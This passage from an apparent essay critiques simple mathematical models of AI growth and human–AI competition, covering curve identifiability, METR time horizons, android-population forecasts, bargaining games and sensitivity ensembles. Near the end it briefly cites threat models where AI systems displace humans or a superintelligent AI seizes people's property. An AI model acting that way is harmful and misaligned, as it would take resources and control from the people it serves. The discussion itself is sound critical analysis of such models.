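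|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.34 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 55 | 52 | 38 |
| 20 | 2,981 | 753 | 97 |
| 30 | 162,755 | 994 | 100 |

The curves differ by at most 1 per cent in years 0 to 4, so a measurement error of that size would make it impossible to tell which one is right. If people and AI share a supply of 500 units, AI takes all of it after about 16 years on the exponential curve and about 17 on the curve with the higher ceiling, but it never takes more than a fifth on the curve with the lower ceiling.

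A parameter is identifiable if data can determine its value. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, because only one ceiling could produce a given set of perfect data. But it is not practically identifiable from five early points with 1 per cent errors, because curves with a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 or no ceiling fit those points about equally well. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) examines both properties for curves that forecasters fit to epidemics.

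A more flexible curve can make the problem worse. The Richards curve, an example in *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models*, replaces the logistic factor 1 − C/K with 1 − (C/K)^β. The exponent β controls how early growth starts to slow, so we now have to estimate both β and the ceiling K from the same few data points.

Epidemics also grow exponentially at first. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model that included a lockdown to Spain's Covid-19 figures up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the figures well but gave only a 26 per cent chance that the lockdown would make infections peak. Infections peaked around 18 April. Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast may have been reasonable for the earlier, looser lockdown.

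The researchers then generated error-free data from their own model, using settings under which the lockdown fails. The fit to these data still gave the lockdown a 3 per cent chance of succeeding. With those settings, infections in the model grow by about 40 per cent a day at first and 2 per cent a day later, and they keep growing until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. Slower growth in AI's electricity use would likewise not prove that this use was about to level off.

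METR's time horizons have led to a similar dispute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for models released up to November 2025. The S-curve fitted these results more closely than METR's exponential curve, although the two methods minimised different errors. Its growth was fastest on 6 June 2025, halfway to its ceiling, so under this curve time horizons could only double once more from their fitted level that day.

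*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reproduces METR's plot up to May 2026, which still shows exponential growth, so the simple S-curve has matched the data poorly. Ge and colleagues also proposed a curve with separate parts for basic ability and reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so data that end in May can't test it. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't rule out either view.

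The unit of measurement also affects the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Even fifteen centuries of data may not be enough. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, discuss a formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960:

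population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula fitted population estimates from the year 400 to 1958 very well. But it gives 96 billion people for 2025, when there were about 8.2 billion, and an infinite population in November 2026. The gap between the formula and the actual population has been obvious since the late 1970s. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues still consider the formula the best description of the roughly 290 years of industrial-era growth before the pattern changed about six decades ago.

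### When will androids outnumber humans?

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) applies population equations to humanoid robots. "Outnumber" here means only that there are more robots than people, not that robots take power or resources. In the model, the human population follows a United Nations projection, and the androids do not affect it.

The android data are estimates and forecasts. The series starts with about 10,000 androids in 2025 and ends with a billion in 2050, a figure the researchers take from a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley. Ten points in between copy the timing of the bank's forecast for the United States. The researchers force five curves through both end points and compare how well they match the rest. Their preferred curve, the generalised Trachenko–Zaccone (TZ) equation, is

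da/dt = (q + r × a) × e^(K × a^γ)

Here a is the number of androids in billions, q is production that doesn't depend on how many androids already exist, and r is how fast the industry expands as androids become common. If K is negative, growth slows as the number of androids rises, and γ controls when the slowdown begins. In the simpler version of the equation, γ is 1.

| Curve | Typical error, as a factor | Androids in 2100 if the curve continues |
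|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.2 | 10 billion billion |
| Logistic | 1.6 | 1 billion |
| Gompertz (a slower approach to a ceiling) | 1.2 | About 6 billion |
| Simpler TZ | 1.1 | About 2 billion |
| Generalised TZ | 1.03 | 4 billion |

Only the last figure for 2100 is the paper's own, and the others come from refitting the same curves to the same points. The exponential curve passes the human population in about 2055, and the other four stay below the 10.2 billion people that the UN projects for 2100. The Gompertz and simpler TZ curves both fit fairly well, but one gives about three times as many androids as the other. The close fit of the generalised curve is weak evidence about real robots, because ten of the twelve points it was fitted to repeat the shape of a single forecast.

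The paper gets its dates by adding a term for androids that help to build more androids:

extra growth = μ × a × e^(K_R × a)

μ is the basic rate, and K_R measures whether androids become more or less productive as their number rises. With μ at 0.04 from 2050 onwards, androids outnumber people in about 2083 if K_R is 0.05, in 2090 if it is zero, and only around 2100 if it is −0.05. Nobody has measured K_R or established its sign. To bring the date forward to 2050, the researchers start the extra production in 2035 with μ at 0.205 and K_R at 0.10, which they call an extreme stress test. The paper's dates therefore range from 2050 to after 2100, if it happens at all, and all of that variation comes from a term with no data behind it.

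### Problems that better data would not solve

Some models have many equilibria and give no reason to expect one over another. Suppose humans and AI each claim part of 100 units of power. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it claimed, and otherwise neither gets anything. Claims of 50 and 50 are a Nash equilibrium, but so are 99 and 1, or 1 and 99, because a side that raises its claim gets nothing and a side that lowers it gets less. The folk theorem allows a similarly wide range of outcomes in repeated games. A modeller can add a rule that selects the equal split, but then the prediction comes from that rule.

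Treating each side as a single player causes a different problem. Suppose people form three equal blocs with these preferences about new data centres:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban them | Tax them | Leave them alone |
| B | Tax them | Leave them alone | Ban them |
| C | Leave them alone | Ban them | Tax them |

Two of the three blocs prefer a ban to a tax, two prefer a tax to leaving data centres alone, and two prefer leaving them alone to a ban. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no single objective for "humankind" can reproduce them.

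The AI side may be divided too. Suppose humans control 20 per cent of a region's computing, two rival groups of AI systems control 40 per cent each, and any alliance with more than half sets the rules for sharing power. In a two-player model, the AI side has 80 per cent and decides everything. With three players, either AI group could win with human support, and humans could ask for a share of the power in return. But more players don't always help people. In the fish war, ten users leave much less of the stock than two do.

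The competing sides may each consist of people and the AI systems working for them, as when two countries compete for gas turbines. A model with one human player and one AI player cannot represent that contest.

Most of the models also keep their parameters fixed while technology and law change. In the basic ecological model, AI displaces humans because it can sustain itself at a resource level of 0.15, while humans need 0.20. Suppose technology lowers the level humans need by 1 per cent per unit of time, while the level AI needs stays the same. Humans then grow from 5 units to about 6 over 30 units of time, while the AI population peaks below 0.6 and eventually dies out. If the level AI needs fell just as fast, AI would keep its advantage. The long-run result therefore depends on how fast each side improves, which the original equations leave out.

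Even when a model fits closely at first, its long-run conclusion can still depend on its assumptions. The human equation in the androids paper stays within 13 million people of the UN projection from 2025 to 2050. With fixed parameters, however, the population it predicts can only rise, while the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then a decline. Zaccone and colleagues therefore use the UN figures instead of the equation after 2050.

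A long-run result may also come too late to matter. *Sustainability, collapse and oscillations of global climate, population and economy* (Nitzbon, Heitzig and Parlitz, 2017) simulates a simple world with five variables: carbon in plants and soils, carbon in the air, carbon in fossil fuels, human population, and capital. Two of the runs differ only in how productively people use biomass such as wood and crops. Population and the economy develop in much the same way in both runs for about 800 years. Then one society collapses within about 200 years, while the other settles at around 10 billion people.

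Temperature and vegetation start to differ centuries earlier, but anyone who watched only population and output would miss the warning. Nitzbon and colleagues hold the use of biomass fixed but note that policy could change it. The eventual collapse in their model is therefore not a forecast for a society that has eight centuries to respond.

The path to a long-run result can also rule that result out. Suppose a shortage makes a population of 8 billion shrink by 10 per cent a year for 220 years, after which it recovers fully. The equations may allow this recovery even though only seven-tenths of a person would remain after 220 years. A modeller who reported only the final steady state would describe an extinct population as recovered.

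### Changing the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's results change when its inputs change. The simplest method changes one input at a time, which can miss the effect of changing several together. In the androids paper, if K_R is zero, androids can maintain their own numbers only if each one contributes more than one replacement before it wears out. An android that contributes 0.08 of a new one each year for 10 years contributes only 0.8 in total. Raising the yearly contribution to 0.095 gives 0.95, and extending the android's life to 12 years gives 0.96. Neither change is enough alone, but together they give 1.14.

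Zaccone and colleagues use an ensemble of 4,096 runs, each with a different combination of five inputs. They choose the combinations by Latin-hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into 4,096 slices and takes one value from each, so the values cover the whole range. For each combination, they calculate how many new androids each existing one must contribute per year for androids to match the human population by 2100. The median is 0.18, and 95 per cent of the values lie between about 0.10 and 0.34.

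They then calculate how strongly each input affects this requirement. A rank correlation near −1 means a higher input nearly always goes with a lower requirement, and one near zero means the input hardly matters.

| Input | Range | Rank correlation with required production |
|---|---|---|
| Service life | 5 to 20 years | −0.68 |
| Year in which androids start building androids | 2030 to 2050 | −0.45 |
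| K_R | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.44 |
| Androids in 2050 | 300 million to 2 billion | −0.12 |
| Androids in 2025 | 1,000 to 100,000 | −0.09 |

In the second row, a later start lowers the requirement even though it leaves less time. In the stress test for 2050, a later start raises it. With K_R at zero, the required μ is 0.237 for a start in 2030 and 0.331 for a start in 2040. The results differ because ordinary factories in the ensemble stop making androids as soon as androids take over, so a later start means a larger initial stock, while in the stress test the factories keep making them. The direction of an effect can therefore depend on an assumption that the ensemble never varies.

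The proportions in an ensemble, like those in Lo and Zhao's random draws, are not real-world probabilities unless the modeller has evidence for how likely each input is. A 2026 model by EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes how cooperative and uncooperative AI systems spread. Its randomly sampled parameters allow both good and bad outcomes.

An ensemble can still show which conclusions hold across a wide range of inputs. To test the equations, a modeller also has to try different ones, as in the comparison of android curves.

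### What earlier models achieved

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, developed equations for arms races between the world wars. In a symmetrical version, x and y are two countries' levels of arms, and each changes according to

dx/dt = k × y − a × x + g

dy/dt = k × x − a × y + g

Here k is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a is how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it, and g is any standing grievance. If a and g are both 1, the two countries settle at 10 units of arms each when k is 0.9 and at 20 when k is 0.95, but their arms grow without limit when k is 1 or more.

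Richardson applied his equations to the two European alliances before the First World War and found that they fitted the growth in combined military spending almost exactly. But he had only four yearly increases to compare, and many other equations would have fitted them too. Later studies of other rivalries had mixed results, and some found that a country's own previous budget explained its spending better than its rival's did. Richardson described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. His main achievement with them was to show how two countries could drive each other into an endless race even if neither wanted one.

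*The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and three colleagues published in 1972, simulated world population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, population and industry grow into the twenty-first century and then collapse. Graham Turner reported in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 had followed this run closely. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios and found that two fit most closely. One ends in a collapse caused mainly by pollution, and in the other, new technology prevents a severe collapse.

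This is a respectable record for the period of growth, but it provides little evidence about a later collapse, because the scenarios had barely separated by the time of these comparisons. Both simulated societies in the model by Nitzbon and colleagues, which belongs to the same tradition, would also have passed such a test for centuries.

### What a simple model can establish

The best defence of simple models is that they can refute claims that something must happen, even if they don't forecast well. Such a claim covers every case that meets its conditions, so one consistent counterexample refutes it, however unrealistic the numbers. In the enlarged supply example, AI triples the energy supply and humans still decline, which refutes the claim that a larger supply must benefit people. Someone could rescue the claim by adding a condition, such as a law that gives people part of the new supply,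 but then the argument would be about whether that law would exist and last.

A model can also expose a hidden premise. In the market model of AI takeover, a superintelligent AI system gains more by taking people's property than by trading for it only because the model assumes that seizure is costless. That premise is easy to miss because the conclusion may sound obvious.

Finally, a model can show which quantity is worth measuring. In the androids ensemble, the androids' service life matters most, and even a hundredfold uncertainty about their number in 2025 hardly matters. A researcher with a limited budget would therefore learn more from following a few thousand androids until they wear out than from an exact count today. Zaccone and colleagues also recommend measuring the share of robot-making work that robots do and the resources each robot requires. Modellers could use the resource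 figure to add competition for energy and materials, which Zaccone and colleagues' equations leave out.
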